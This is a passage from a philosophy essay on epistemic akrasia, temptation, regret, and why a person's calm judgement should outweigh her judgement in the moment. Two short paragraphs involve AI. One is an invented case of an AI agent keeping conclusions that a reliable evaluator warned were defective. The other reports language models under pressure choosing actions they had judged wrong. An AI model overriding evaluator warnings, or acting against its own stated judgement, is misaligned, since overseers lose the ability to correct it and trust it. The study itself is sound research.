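Suppose Nadia does get the figures right at nine. She accepts that her evidence counts strongly against her having changed her mind, but she still cannot help believing that she has. She is now epistemically akratic, meaning that she believes something while also believing that her evidence does not justify it. The mistaken Nadia of the earlier sections is not akratic, because she thinks her belief about herself is well founded.

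Campos (2020), in *Disclaiming Epistemic Akrasia*, explains that philosophers model epistemic akrasia on ordinary akrasia. The person must recognise that her belief conflicts with her own judgement about what to believe, and it must have been possible for her not to hold that belief. Some philosophers deny that anyone could meet both conditions. Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argue that our beliefs give us our sense of what the facts and the evidence are, so if we held a belief that went against the evidence, we would not see the conflict. Others object that we lack the direct control over our beliefs that we have over our actions.

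Campos replies to one version of Pettit and Smith's argument by saying that a judgement about the evidence may normally produce the matching belief but occasionally fail to. Such a failure is hard to imagine for a belief about the colour of a wall, but easier for beliefs that people care about. In an example of Mele's, Wilma judges that there is very strong evidence that her twelve-year-old son has been experimenting with drugs. We can easily imagine that she still doesn't believe he has.

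Philosophers also dispute whether such a person could be *rational*. Sophie Horowitz imagines a detective who works through the night on a jewel theft and correctly concludes that his evidence points to Lucy. His partner then tells him that nine of his last ten late-night conclusions were sloppy. If he accepts this but stays confident of Lucy's guilt, he has to think that she did it even though his evidence probably doesn't point to her, and that he reached the truth by luck. If he did this night after night, he could conclude that he was remarkably good at identifying thieves by bad reasoning. Horowitz thinks he should become less confident that Lucy is guilty, though she allows that akratic beliefs may be rational in unusual cases where people have reason to expect their evidence to mislead them.

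Michael Titelbaum also thinks that epistemic akrasia is always irrational, but he thinks the detective should revise the other belief. On his view, a person cannot be rationally mistaken about what rationality requires. Since the detective's evidence does support Lucy's guilt, he should not let his partner persuade him that it doesn't. Lasonen-Aarnio thinks the detective can keep both beliefs. The evidence about the theft can justify him in thinking that Lucy is guilty, while his record justifies him in thinking that he has probably misread that evidence.

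These philosophers need not disagree about Nadia's mistake, because her belief that she has changed her mind was never well supported. They would disagree if, at nine on another Thursday, she concluded by good reasoning that late nights caused her bad mornings, while knowing that she usually reasons poorly in front of an open bottle. Horowitz's argument suggests that she should be less confident in her conclusion until she has reconsidered it, while Titelbaum's suggests that she may stand by it. Lasonen-Aarnio could say that the conclusion is justified but that keeping it shows a bad disposition, because Nadia would have kept a poorly supported one just as readily.

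Agolli questions whether that last criticism always applies to artificial agents. In an invented example, an AI agent reaches 1,000 conclusions, and a reliable evaluator warns that the reasoning behind each was probably defective. The agent decides which conclusions to keep using an internal signal that tracks sound reasoning, but it cannot access that signal when it assesses itself. It keeps 101 conclusions that it rejects when assessing itself, and 57 of these came from sound reasoning. Withdrawing all 101 would lose more than it gained, although the rejected conclusions are still worth checking. Agolli does not claim that any existing system works this way.

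In *Principled Under Pressure*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) measured something closer to practical akrasia. Language models chose an action in a scenario and, separately, judged which action was right for a person in that position. In 19 per cent of the scenarios selected by its own choices, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct mostly chose an action it had judged wrong, compared with 10 per cent in versions without pressure. The uncertainty range for that difference just reached zero, but a more sensitive measure showed a clear effect. Across the whole set of scenarios, two of five models showed a gap due to pressure. In both, reasoning about the stakes before choosing moved choices towards the model's own judgement.

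Nadia would be in the position of Agolli's agent only if something in her distinguished her sound evening conclusions from her unsound ones, even though she could not say how. People may sometimes have such a capacity. Emily learned something about her doctorate from her restlessness that she kept missing in her careful reviews. But the only sign Nadia has at nine is that she feels sure, and she would feel just as sure if the wine alone had produced her conclusion.

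## Regret, written records and other people as checks

Feeling sure doesn't help Nadia at nine, so she may do better to consider what she wrote down earlier, what she will think later, or what somebody else thinks. Adam Smith, in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments*, explains why people need such help. We examine our conduct when we are about to act and again afterwards, and he thinks we are partial both times, especially when impartiality matters most.

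Passion distorts our view before we act. If we try to see the matter as a stranger would, we get only "instantaneous glimpses", which are not quite accurate even while they last. Smith borrows the philosopher Nicolas Malebranche's remark that the passions all justify themselves for as long as we feel them. Once the passion has gone, we can judge ourselves almost as coolly as a stranger would, but often we can then only regret what we did, and the regret may not prevent the same mistake next time. Even this later judgement is seldom quite honest. Some people deliberately stir up an old hatred because without it they would have to admit that they acted unjustly. Similarly, Nadia might dwell on Friday on how dreadful her Thursday had been, so that the glass would still seem reasonable.

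Smith uses these failures to argue against philosophers who thought that people judge conduct with a special moral sense. With such a sense, we would perceive our own passions more directly than anyone else's and so should judge ourselves more accurately than our neighbours, but in fact we judge ourselves less accurately.

### Rules learned by watching others

Smith's remedy is to form general rules in advance. We see other people do things that shock us, hear everyone around us condemn them, and resolve never to do the same. The rule comes from many such reactions, so a man who sees someone murder a trusting friend is horrified without needing a rule against murder.

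A rule that someone has already adopted can correct his judgement when he is in a rage. Adam Smith imagines a furious man who would gladly kill an enemy over what may have been a slight provocation. If the man had never considered such an act before, he would judge it quite just and suppose that any impartial spectator agreed. But he has seen how horrible other people's revenges look and has made it an inviolable rule to abstain from them, so he holds back. The economist Vernon Smith (2025), in *Of the nature of self-deceit*, emphasises how little thought this takes. He argues that feelings overwhelm contemplation in the heat of the moment, but also drive rules that we have learned without noticing and that serve us well.

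Nadia could have formed her rule in this way, by watching a colleague struggle through Friday meetings. At nine, she would know from the rule that this glass is of a kind she condemned when she had nothing to gain from it, but not whether she was right to condemn it. Adam Smith's rules begin as shared reactions, so they can also pass on shared errors. The landlord, for example, may have learned to turn people away because he heard his father's friends approve of it.

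Having had a rule also doesn't show that Nadia still accepts it, but Smith describes a sign that she may. If the furious man does break his rule, he hesitates and trembles first, and is "secretly conscious" of breaking something he resolved in all his cool hours to keep. If Nadia stands for a minute with the corkscrew in her hand and cannot say why, she may still hold her old judgement. The sign is weak, because people also hesitate before breaking a habit they have good reason to give up.

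### A note written on Sunday

Suppose Nadia writes down her judgement one Sunday afternoon, with the date and her reasons, and sticks the page to the refrigerator. The record protects her against misremembering her old opinion, as people did in Wolfe and Williams's experiments, but on Thursday she remembers it correctly. The record is more useful as a list of what she has already considered. If she wrote "wine is pleasant, and I sometimes miss it", and her reason for a glass at nine is that it would be pleasant, she can see that she has already taken that reason into account.

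She cannot tell from the note on the refrigerator whether her old reasons still hold. If her doctor writes on Wednesday that a medicine has been causing the bad mornings, the note will be unchanged, and she would be foolish to obey it. She can reduce this problem by also writing down what would make her reconsider, such as a month of equally bad mornings without any wine. At nine she can then check whether that has happened, without deciding how much the glass is worth to her.

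What she writes also depends on when she writes it. She may exaggerate in a note written during a headache, and later defer to it only because it is in her handwriting. Some people in the choice blindness experiments seem to have deferred to their altered answers for the same reason.

She would learn more from a diary than from a single note. Suppose that over 40 evenings with a bottle open, she records that a glass seemed fine on 24, and that by the next morning she had returned to her usual view after 23 of them. She would then know that a glass seems fine to her on most such evenings and that the impression hardly ever lasts. She is likely to get these figures wrong if she has to estimate them at nine. The figures would be less reliable if she had drunk the wine on most of those evenings, since she might then have written the morning entries to excuse herself.

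### What the pianist will think after the concert

Nadia could ask how she will feel about the glass afterwards instead of consulting the past. Bratman has developed this idea the most. In one of his cases, retold in Metapsychology's *Faces of Intention*, a pianist knows that alcohol with dinner will impair his playing at the concert he is about to give. He prefers to play well and is not a compulsive drinker, but he drinks the wine when dinner comes.

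Suppose a pianist had planned to refuse wine at dinner, but at dinner he ranks the wine above a better performance. On a common view of practical rationality, he should do whatever he ranks highest when he acts, so he would be irrational to keep to his plan. Joseph Alberts's *Bratman on Intending* describes the two theories of planning that Bratman wanted to improve on. A "sophisticated" planner makes only plans she will still favour when the time comes, so a pianist who knew dinner would change his preferences could not plan to refuse the wine at all. A "resolute" planner carries out whatever plan was best when she made it, provided nothing unforeseen has happened and her basic values are the same. She refuses the wine, but she is too rigid in other cases.

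The standard example of this rigidity is Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin at noon tomorrow. The toxin will make you ill for a day or two but do no lasting harm. He can reliably detect intentions and will pay in the morning, before you have to drink. By noon you either have the money or you don't, and drinking will only make you sick, but a resolute planner would drink the toxin anyway.

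Bratman separates these cases by what the person will think later. His reasoning, as Alberts quotes it, runs roughly as follows:

1. If you keep to your earlier intention, you will be glad of it.
2. If you abandon it, you will wish that you had kept to it.
3. So, other things being equal, you should keep to it, even though you would now rather not.

The pianist meets both conditions, because after the concert he will be glad if he refused the wine and sorry if he drank it. Someone about to drink the toxin meets neither. This is Bratman's no-regret condition. It applies to what the person will think at an "appropriate later time", so the pianist still meets it even if he feels sorry as the waiter takes the bottle away.

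Bratman (2005), in *Personal Rules and Rational Willpower*, explains why a feeling the pianist does not yet have should matter to him. His example is a diner who likes to work in the evening and has a policy of drinking only one glass of wine. When someone offers her a second, she ranks having it "just this once" above refusing, though she still ranks a life of one-glass dinners above a life of two-glass dinners. People need their plans to be fairly stable, so there is a presumption in favour of her policy. That presumption can be overridden, and ordinarily her clear present ranking would be enough to do so. Bratman calls keeping to a policy regardless "policy worship". But someone who plans her life normally identifies with how she will see things later, so if the diner knows she will regret acting on her present ranking, it loses its usual authority over what she should do. *Temptation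 and the Agent's Standpoint* (2014) develops the same idea, that the regret she expects can be part of her present standpoint.

The diner knows that she will regret the second glass. The mistaken Nadia expects no regret, because she believes at nine that she has changed her mind for good and so will have no objection on Friday to having had a drink. Both of Bratman's conditions then seem to her to fail. The test works for someone who admits that she is tempted, but it misses Nadia's error. She could still base her forecast on her record instead of her present opinion. If she has thought "I've changed my mind" on six earlier evenings and regretted the glass every time, she has good reason to expect regret on the seventh, however settled the matter seems.

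When regret does come, it is useful evidence. Aristotle used it to tell the incontinent man from the intemperate one. But Nadia might regret the glass on Friday because she has changed her mind back, or because she has a headache.

The philosopher Chrisoula Andreou has questioned whether Bratman's main case shows what he intends it to show. She argues that on one reading it is not clearly a case of giving in to temptation, and that on another it raises a somewhat different problem from the one he describes, which his solution does not directly address. The one-glass policy shows how both points might be true. The diner can think a second glass worth having tonight while consistently preferring a life of one-glass dinners. If she makes only one exception, it is hard to say what temptation she has given in to. If she makes one every night, she ends up with the life she ranks lower, even though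 each extra glass seemed worth having by itself. Her difficulty is then how to judge the glasses as a series. Expected regret may not help, since on any given morning she may find little to regret about the night before.

### Regretting that one trusted oneself

Hinchman (2010), in *Conspiracy, Commitment, and the Self*, accepts that future regret matters but thinks that Bratman has misidentified what the person would regret. He changes the toxin case by adding a second billionaire, who will pay another million if you still intend to drink when noon comes and have not reopened the question. You now expect to be glad if you carry out the intention, because keeping it without reconsidering brings in the second million. You expect to be sorry if you do not, because you will have lost that million by reconsidering. Both of Bratman's conditions hold. Yet Hinchman thinks you can no more form the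 intention than you could before, since each payment rewards you for being in a state of mind and neither gives you a reason to drink. (He had once thought that you could form it, and says in a footnote that he has changed his mind.)

He proposes that the relevant regret is about trust. Someone who carries out an intention without reopening the question trusts the earlier self who formed it. She can regret this trust without regretting the result, and vice versa. If Nadia has a glass of wine on Thursday and snow closes the office on Friday, she may be glad she drank it and still wonder how she believed what she told herself at nine. If she had gone to bed sober and slept badly because of a neighbour's party, she might be sorry about her evening but would have no reason to think she had been wrong to trust her rule.

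Regret over a judgement that a person can no longer make sense of is better evidence that her judgement merely shifted than regret about consequences. If she regrets drinking because she feels ill the next morning, that shows only that the wine was strong. If she cannot make sense of what she thought, although she remembers it and has learned nothing since, then the thought probably depended on the wine. Hinchman describes this feeling as "creepy" more than ashamed, like that of people who once belonged to a cause and can't see how it ever represented them. This evidence is still fallible, because she may not understand her former reasons only because she has forgotten them.

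Another of Hinchman's cases, from *What on Earth Was I Thinking?*, counts against relying on just any regret one expects to feel. You are about to join a cult that will teach you to hate your parents. You love them now, and you plan to spend a week showing them so before you go. You fully expect to regret the week soon afterwards and for the rest of your life. This does not make the plan unstable or give you any reason to drop it. The same is true in more ordinary cases. Someone of twenty may expect to be stuffier at fifty, with values that suit her life then but are no better than her present ones, and she need not plan her twenties around those later values.

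Hinchman concludes that an intention depends on a future that the person *projects*, which may differ from the one she expects. She imagines looking back from a point where the plan is complete, in a way that continues the thinking behind it, and asks whether she would regret having trusted herself. The regret must also be fair. If her parents have grown bitter and now denounce almost everything they did in their youth, including much that made good sense, she may foresee that she will do the same. Hinchman calls this self-recrimination, not regret, and thinks it should not disturb her plans. It would also be unfair to regret trusting herself because of circumstances she could not have foreseen.

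These refinements handle the cult case, but they make the later self a less independent check. If Nadia's later self continues her present thinking, it will also continue any mistakes in it. Hinchman describes an addict who has resolved to give up drugs but plans a trip to his dealer, looking ahead to a time when he will not regret having continued "just one more time". At nine, Nadia can likewise imagine a Friday without regret. Hinchman is explaining what makes an intention coherent, and a foolish intention can be coherent too. If she wants to know whether her judgement has shifted, she does better to ask what she will actually think when the bottle is closed, provided that no cult will have influenced her by then.

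### Glad of a wrong choice

Being glad of a choice can mislead, just as regret can. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, describes wondering one evening whether to work on a paper or go to a film. She realised that the next day she would be glad if she had worked, and concluded that she should work. This seems to be excellent reasoning. She then imagines a fourteen-year-old girl who is thinking of having a baby. If the girl conceives now, she will love the child, be glad that it exists and not wish that she had waited. By the same reasoning she should conceive now, but almost everyone agrees that she should wait.

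Harman argues that love need not have warped the mother's judgement. The mother may see clearly that her life would have gone better if she had waited, and that she would have loved a later child just as much. She still prefers things as they are because she loves this child, and that is reasonable. The same preference was not reasonable when she was fourteen, because there was then no child for her to love.

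Harman thinks the bad reasoning depends on a principle about desires that resembles van Fraassen's principle about beliefs. It holds that if a person reasonably believes that she will later reasonably prefer something, and that she will then be in no worse a position to judge, she should prefer it now. The principle may be correct for beliefs, since beliefs aim at the truth and the truth about a given matter does not change. It fails for preferences, because what it is reasonable to prefer depends partly on whom one loves and what sort of person one has become. (Her other main example is of parents who decide against a cochlear implant for a deaf baby. She thinks they should prefer to cure the baby, and admits that this claim is controversial.)

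How glad someone will be about a choice is also a poor guide to whether they should make it. Harman imagines Mary, who has four children and is only just coping. If she has a fifth, the whole family will be considerably worse off, but she will be passionately glad of the baby. If she doesn't, she will be mildly glad that she was sensible. She should still decide against a fifth child, even though she would be gladder if she had one.

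Suppose Nadia drinks on Thursday, talks to the visitor until midnight, and makes the closest friend of her life. For years afterwards she is glad that she opened the bottle. Her gladness does not show that her judgement at nine was sound, because she had no idea then how the evening would turn out. It also does not show that she had changed her mind, since she may be glad of that one evening and still refuse wine on every other. Harman still thinks that "I'll be glad I did it" is usually a good reason, because people are usually glad of a choice when it was the better one. It stops being a good reason when the person can see that she will be glad because of something else, such as misleading evidence or an attachment she has not yet formed.

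None of this refutes Bratman directly. The girl will be glad whichever choice she makes, whereas Bratman's pianist will be glad if he refuses the wine and sorry if he drinks it. Harman considers a principle very like Bratman's and leaves open whether it is true. She says it would fail if there were reasonable aversions as well as reasonable attachments, so that someone could reasonably regret a choice that was right and best in every way she ought to care about. Harman has not found a convincing example.

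### An adviser who is not tempted

Other people can be sober when Nadia is not. Smith thought that if we saw ourselves as others see us, or as they would if they knew everything, we would have to reform because we could not bear the sight. But others seldom know everything. The visitor in the kitchen has no craving, but he has never seen one of Nadia's Fridays either. If she has worked out that late nights caused the bad mornings, he may take this for an excuse. His ignorance is easier to fix than her craving, because she can tell him what she has found, whereas more information won't stop her drinking.

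Nadia's sister would be a better adviser. She could remind Nadia that she said the same thing in March and again in May, which Nadia might prefer not to recall. She could also ask whether Nadia means to accept the invitation for Tuesday, to find out whether the new verdict has changed the rest of her plans. But like the visitor, she can't see into Nadia's mind, and she may have motives of her own. If she disapproves of alcohol, she will be slow to believe any change of mind that favours it.

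The presence of other people is not enough to prevent self-deception. Smith opens his chapter by saying that even when a real and impartial spectator stands beside us, our passions can lead "the man within the breast" to give a false report. People can also choose their audience. Hinchman points out, in discussing deception, that what someone is doing need not make sense to everyone to make sense to her, because she can always imagine explaining it to a co-conspirator. Nadia could easily explain the glass to a friend who also wanted one. Explaining it to someone willing to tell her that her reasons are feeble would be a better test.

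### The Russian and his wife

People sometimes go beyond seeking advice and give someone else the power to overrule them. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagines a young nineteenth-century Russian who will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically, and which can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise never to consent, even if he asks her to. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them, she should think that he has ceased to exist and regard the man who remains as a corrupted later self.

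In middle age he asks her to revoke the document. Parfit suggests that she may feel bound to refuse, because she made her promise to the young man and the older man cannot release her from it. On Parfit's view of personal identity, we speak of earlier and later selves to indicate how weak the psychological connections between them have become.

The Russian's wife has no mistake to detect, because her husband has changed his mind over decades and is right when he says so. If Nadia asked her sister on Wednesday to take the bottle home, and rang on Thursday evening to demand it back, her sister would refuse because of a judgement that Nadia still held and would affirm again by the weekend. The Russian's wife, however, has to side with a judgement that nobody now holds, unless she holds it herself. Her husband may have become selfish, or he may have learned that the last estate to be broken up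 in this way left the peasants in debt, and she cannot tell which from his promise. If he has learned this, he was wrong as a young man to be confident that any change in him would be corruption.

### Directives written between episodes of illness

Some people with bipolar disorder, an illness that brings episodes of mania and depression, write self-binding directives, sometimes called Ulysses contracts. In such a directive, a person who is well asks doctors to treat her during a future episode even if she refuses at the time. She may list the signs that an episode has begun and the drugs she will accept, and say when she wants to go into hospital.

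In an online survey in late 2017, Tania Gergel and colleagues asked people in the United Kingdom what they thought of self-binding. Of the 932 respondents who said a clinician had diagnosed them with bipolar disorder, 565 wrote a reply. The researchers sorted the replies by whether the writer approved and why, and published the results in *The Lancet Psychiatry* in 2021.

| Response to self-binding directives | People | Share of replies | Main reasons |
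|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsed | 463 | 82% | Their thinking becomes distorted when they are unwell |
| Ambivalent | 37 | 7% | Practical doubts about drafting and using the document |
| Rejected | 65 | 12% | Practical doubts, the validity of their thinking when unwell, human rights |

Of those who endorsed the directives, 411 mentioned a definite change in how they think and decide during an episode. They knew from experience how an episode would affect their judgement, and they wanted someone to act on that knowledge when they could not. The sample was not random, since people chose to take part and about four in ten did not answer this question. Respondents were also judging a proposal, and might feel differently once they were in hospital.

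Some countries' laws now provide for such documents, but do not always make them binding. The Netherlands has recognised self-binding directives in its mental health law since 2008. In England and Wales, the Mental Health Act 2025 promotes "advance choice documents", which record what a patient wants but which clinicians can override. Some clinical evidence supports documents that can be overridden. In 2022, Aurélie Tinland and colleagues published a French trial of 394 people with serious mental illness. One group was offered a peer worker's help in writing an advance directive, and the other received usual care. Over the next year, hospitals admitted 27 per cent of the first group against their will and 40 per cent of the second. The trial did not test what happens when doctors enforce a directive against a patient's objections.

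The main philosophical objection to a self-binding directive is that it lets one self rule another. A patient writes the directive while calm but must live under it when she no longer is. Both selves are the patient, but the later one is held in the locked ward. Some people who rejected the directives made a similar point by defending the validity of what they think while unwell. A manic person may, for example, be right that her marriage is unhappy.

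One reply is that doctors who ignore the directive also favour one self over the other, the one who is speaking at the time. They need a better reason for choosing, and the majority in the survey gave one. These people preferred their earlier judgement because they had been through episodes before, had recovered, and had concluded each time that their thinking had gone wrong, not because it was earlier. The Russian can't say this, since he has never lost his ideals and regained them. Signing is also voluntary, so people who trust their judgement when unwell can decline.

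This reply works only while the woman still agrees with what she wrote. She may later reject the directive for good reasons while she is well, and she must be free to withdraw it then. But during an episode she may also say, and sincerely believe, that she is well and has changed her mind. Her doctor, like the visitor, then has to interpret a confident remark. He has more evidence if she wrote down the signs of an episode in advance, because he can ask whether she has slept this week and how much money she has spent before he asks about the directive.

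## Why considered judgement should have authority, and when it should not

A judgement can have authority because it is more likely to be correct, or because it expresses who the person is, so that she governs herself when she acts on it. Most of the people who endorsed self-binding directives thought their earlier judgement more likely to be right, whereas Parfit's young Russian wanted his to prevail because it expressed who he was.

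A judgement can have one kind of authority without the other. Nadia's doctor may know better than she does what wine does to her sleep, but if he locked up the bottle, he would be governing her. A man who marries unwisely after long thought has made a mistake, but the decision was his own. For each kind, we need to explain why Nadia's judgement at nine o'clock has less authority than her judgement at breakfast, since she made both and the one at nine is more recent.

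### Conditions for judging well

Rawls set aside judgements made in fear or self-interest because he wanted those in which our moral capacities are "most likely to be displayed without distortion". He thought the remaining judgements could still be mistaken. In his method, we compare them with general principles and may revise either when they conflict.

In *The Moral Problem* (1994), the philosopher Michael Smith connects good conditions with reasons more directly, holding that we have reason to do what we would want ourselves to do if we were fully rational. A fully rational person has no false beliefs, has all the relevant true ones, and deliberates well. In later work he stresses that this ideal self is an adviser rather than an example to copy. In a case he borrows from Watson, a squash player wants to smash his racket into his opponent's face after a humiliating defeat. If he were fully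 rational, he would feel no such urge and would walk over to shake hands. But the actual player would hit the man if he got that close, so his ideal self would advise him to leave the court. Similarly, a fully rational Nadia could sit beside an open bottle all evening, but she might advise the actual Nadia to go to bed.

Nadia cannot consult this adviser. At breakfast she is sober, calm and fairly well informed, so her judgement then is decent evidence of what the adviser would say. But it is only evidence, and on some evenings she may learn something that makes her judgement at nine better evidence.

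A sceptic may ask how we decide which conditions are good for judgement. If we call calm a good condition because calm people see that drinking before work is a mistake, we cannot then cite their calm as evidence that they are right. Someone who loved wine might say that people judge pleasure best when they are relaxed, in company and free from the morning's worries, and under those conditions a glass seems fine. Each side would have defined good conditions in a way that favours its own answer. Michael Smith's account is open to the same complaint. If a person deliberates well only when she gives the next morning its proper weight, the definition of good deliberation already includes the verdict against the wine.

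We can avoid some of this circularity by choosing conditions by how they affect judgements we can check independently. Tired people make more mistakes in arithmetic, drunk people misjudge distances, and people selling their houses tend to overestimate the price they will get. Nadia can also check some of her own judgements. At nine she predicts that she will sleep well and be fine at work, and by Friday afternoon she knows whether she was right. If her evening predictions are usually too cheerful and her breakfast ones are not, she has a reason to trust her breakfast judgements, without assuming anything about how much mornings matter.

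This answer covers only the factual part of her judgement, because nothing that happens on Friday can show how much a clear head is worth compared with a glass of wine. She can reasonably suspect that a state that makes her wrong about the facts, always in the direction she wants, also makes her weigh them badly. But this is an inference, and someone who thought her judgement at breakfast was priggish could resist it.

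The best conditions for judgement also depend on the question. A woman who decides at her desk that it is safe to walk home through an unlit park may be calmer than she will be at the gate but judge worse, because she has not seen the two men following people in. A man who has never lost anyone may calmly conclude that going to a colleague's funeral would be a waste of a day. Calm helps when strong feeling would distort what a person already knows, but it can harm her judgement when she would notice something through the feeling.

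### Desires about desires, and values

Harry Frankfurt gave an influential account of the second kind of authority in 1971. He pointed out that people have higher-order desires, which are desires about their own desires. An unwilling addict wants a drug, but he also wants this craving not to move him to act. When he takes the drug, he acts on one of his desires, but Frankfurt thinks the addict himself is on the side of the higher-order desire. Likewise, if Nadia wants the wine but wishes she were not so easily moved by it, her wish, rather than her craving, represents where she stands.

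Watson objected in 1975 that a desire about a desire is still only a desire. If the craving does not represent what the addict really wants simply because he has it, the same should be true of his wish to be rid of it. Frankfurt could appeal to a third-order desire in favour of the wish, but that would need support from a fourth, and so on without end. He had tried to stop the regress by saying that a person can identify decisively with a desire, and that this commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders. He later compared such a person to someone who has checked a sum and stops because he expects further checks to give the same answer.

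This comparison explains how someone can stop without being arbitrary, but it gives no reason to prefer Nadia's judgement at breakfast to her judgement at nine. At nine she may want the wine, like the idea of being someone who can enjoy a glass on a Thursday, and have no wish to think further about it. Higher-order desires need not be calmer, older or more lasting than the desires they are about, so temptation can affect them too.

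Watson proposed looking at a desire's source instead of its place in a hierarchy of desires. He distinguished a person's motivational system, which is everything that moves her to act, from her valuational system, which is the set of considerations that, together with her beliefs about the facts, lead her to judge what to do, all things considered. She acts freely when what moves her agrees with what she values. In one of his examples, a mother feels a sudden urge to drown her screaming baby in the bath. She places no value on drowning the baby, so the urge does not represent her own view, however strong it is.

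Nadia's case is harder, because she does value a glass of wine to some extent, and at nine she judges that she should have one. Watson defines a person's values as the ends and principles she would put forward in "a cool and non-self-deceptive moment". This excludes Nadia's judgement at nine, but only because the definition gives priority to cool moments, so it is open to the same charge of circularity.

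His distinction offers a better answer. At nine Nadia still cares about her work, and the thought of losing her job would still horrify her. Her verdict on the wine therefore fits badly with other things she values at the time. Her breakfast judgement fits them well, so it represents her better, and this answer doesn't require giving cool moments a special status. It also explains why some momentary judgements fully represent a person. If Nadia decides to drink with an old friend who is leaving the country, she expresses a loyalty she has had for years.

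In 1987 Watson raised a difficulty for his own view. A person may wholeheartedly embrace doing something she does not judge best, as when she happily stays at a party although she thinks it would be better to leave. If so, what a person values only partly determines where she stands.

### Governing oneself over time

Frankfurt and Watson mostly ask what determines where a person stands at a single moment. Bratman (2017) asks in *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time* what it takes for her to govern herself over a longer period. He thinks she has to govern herself at each stage, acting from a standpoint coherent enough to amount to a clear position on the matter. Ulysses does not meet this condition when he has himself tied to the mast, because he controls his future conduct by making himself unable to govern it while the Sirens sing.

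The stages must also be connected. If Nadia plans on Monday her answers for an interview on Thursday, she expects her later intention to carry out the earlier one, and at the interview she fits the details to what she prepared. Bratman compares these connections to those between people who act together, though he does not mean that Nadia is really several people. The closest parallel he offers is a cathedral that takes generations to build, since the first builders influence the later ones but not the reverse. He rejects the idea of a bargain between earlier and later selves, because the earlier self will not be there to respond if the later one breaks it.

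He then describes a problem about willpower. Suppose you resolve in the morning to have only one drink at tonight's party, but know that at the party you will think it better to drink more. If you keep to one drink, you will act against your evaluation at the time, which normally counts as a failure of self-governance. If you drink more, you will abandon your plan. Either way, you seem not to govern yourself over time, yet most people would regard keeping the resolution as a central example of doing so.

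Bratman thinks several easy solutions fail. You can't settle the matter by bringing your evaluation at the party into line with what you think at other times, because at the party you believe those other evaluations are mistaken. He also rejects simply valuing steadfastness, because he sees no reason to care about mental tidiness for its own sake. And you often have no earlier efforts to save from going to waste, because all you did that morning was make a decision.

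His own solution is that governing yourself over time can be one of your ends. If you care about it enough, this end and the morning's resolution together shift your standpoint at the party to favour having just one drink. Your evaluation can then change to match, so that having just one drink no longer goes against it. A condition about later regret prevents the same reasoning from implying that people should drink Kavka's toxin.

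Bratman therefore concedes a good deal to the momentary judgement. It normally represents where the person stands, and stops doing so only if something else she cares about at the time outweighs it. He accepts that the aim of self-governance will sometimes be too weak to outweigh it. In Nadia's case, that aim may also not count against the glass. If she believes that she has changed her mind, she will see the glass as part of a revised plan, like a law student who moves from criminal law to tort for good reasons while still intending to qualify.

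The aim of governing oneself also supports bad plans as readily as good ones. The landlord who turns people away because of where they come from has kept to the same policy for thirty years, and he could value this continuity. If so, his prejudice would represent his standpoint very well, but it would be no more likely to be correct.

### Trusting the person who judged

Hinchman (2009) ties a judgement's authority more closely to how the person made it. In *Receptivity and the Will*, he argues that someone who judges that she should do something invites herself to act on that judgement without deliberating again. He compares this to learning ballroom dancing. The instructor leads and decides where the couple go, but the learner still performs her own steps, because she lets the instructor guide her and could stop. Someone on a diet has to follow her own earlier judgement in a similar way.

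A person who follows her considered judgement is trusting herself, and she need not check her own reliability first, since that would mean deliberating again. Her trust is reasonable because she would withdraw it and reopen the question if she had evidence that she had judged badly. Hinchman imagines a dieter whose mother-in-law serves a splendid cherry pie and insists on adding ice cream. The dieter may wonder whether she foresaw this sort of evening when she decided to start the diet. If she did not, she may have good reason to reconsider when to start. But if she mistrusts her judgement and eats the pie without reconsidering, she is akratic.

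Hinchman argues that people cannot create reasons just by judging that they should do something. If someone judges that she should rob a bank, the invitation to trust that judgement gives her a reason to do it only if she really is trustworthy, and she cannot make herself trustworthy by judging that she is. Trustworthiness requires both competence and care. A climber following a guide up Denali relies on him to know where each foot should go and to pay attention to what she needs. Similarly, a person judges well for herself only if she considers how things will be for her when she has to act, including what she will then want and value. She can do this and still reach the wrong conclusion, so this kind of authority is not just a high chance of being correct.

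Nadia's judgement at nine also invites her trust. She has reason to decline because she was not caring for herself properly when she made it. She gave hardly any thought to her later self, who has to get up at six. At breakfast she did consider the evening, since she knew that she would want a drink and that it would be pleasant. She can appreciate this difference at nine. Of these four accounts, Hinchman's gives the clearest reason why the two judgements do not have equal authority, and the reason does not depend on which came first. The same reason would count against her breakfast judgement if she had made it without proper care for herself, for example because she was hung over and wanted to punish herself.

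People can also mistrust themselves too much. In his earlier paper, Hinchman describes a government surveyor who has spent weeks correcting maps of hiking trails. On his day off he loses the path and cannot decide which way it goes, because he keeps applying the standards he would need for a map, although he can see they are pointless here. Nadia would be like him if she refused to decide anything after opening a bottle, even what to cook.

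### Does a past judgement have any special claim?

Brian Hedden denies that a person's earlier judgement has any authority over her just because it was hers. In MIT's *Using reason, again and again*, he says, "We should think of the locus of rationality as the time slice", meaning the person as she is at one time. Lenman's *Reasons without Humans*, a critical review of Hedden's book *Reasons without Persons*, identifies two central claims in it. The first, Synchronicity, is that every requirement of rationality concerns how a person is at a single time. The second, Impartiality, is that her beliefs about what she thinks at other times should affect her in the same way as her beliefs about what other people think.

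One motive for the view is that what it is rational for someone to believe or do seems to depend on her present perspective. If Nadia had lost all memory of the last two years, it would be strange to call her irrational for departing from a judgement she knew nothing about. Another motive comes from imagined cases, such as a machine that makes two copies of a person, in which it is unclear who is the same person as whom. Hedden thinks we should be able to say what it is rational for each copy to believe without first answering that question.

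*Time-slice rationality* (2015) replaces van Fraassen's principle about deferring to one's future opinions with a rule that people should defer to those they take to be experts. On this view, Nadia may not ignore what she thought at breakfast. If she regards her breakfast self as the better judge of wine, she should defer to her, just as she should to a sister who is the better judge. But the breakfast judgement is then at most evidence. If she takes account of it at nine and her evidence still favours the glass, it is not irrational for her to drop it. Switching back and forth every hour would not make her any more irrational either, provided that her attitudes made sense at each time.

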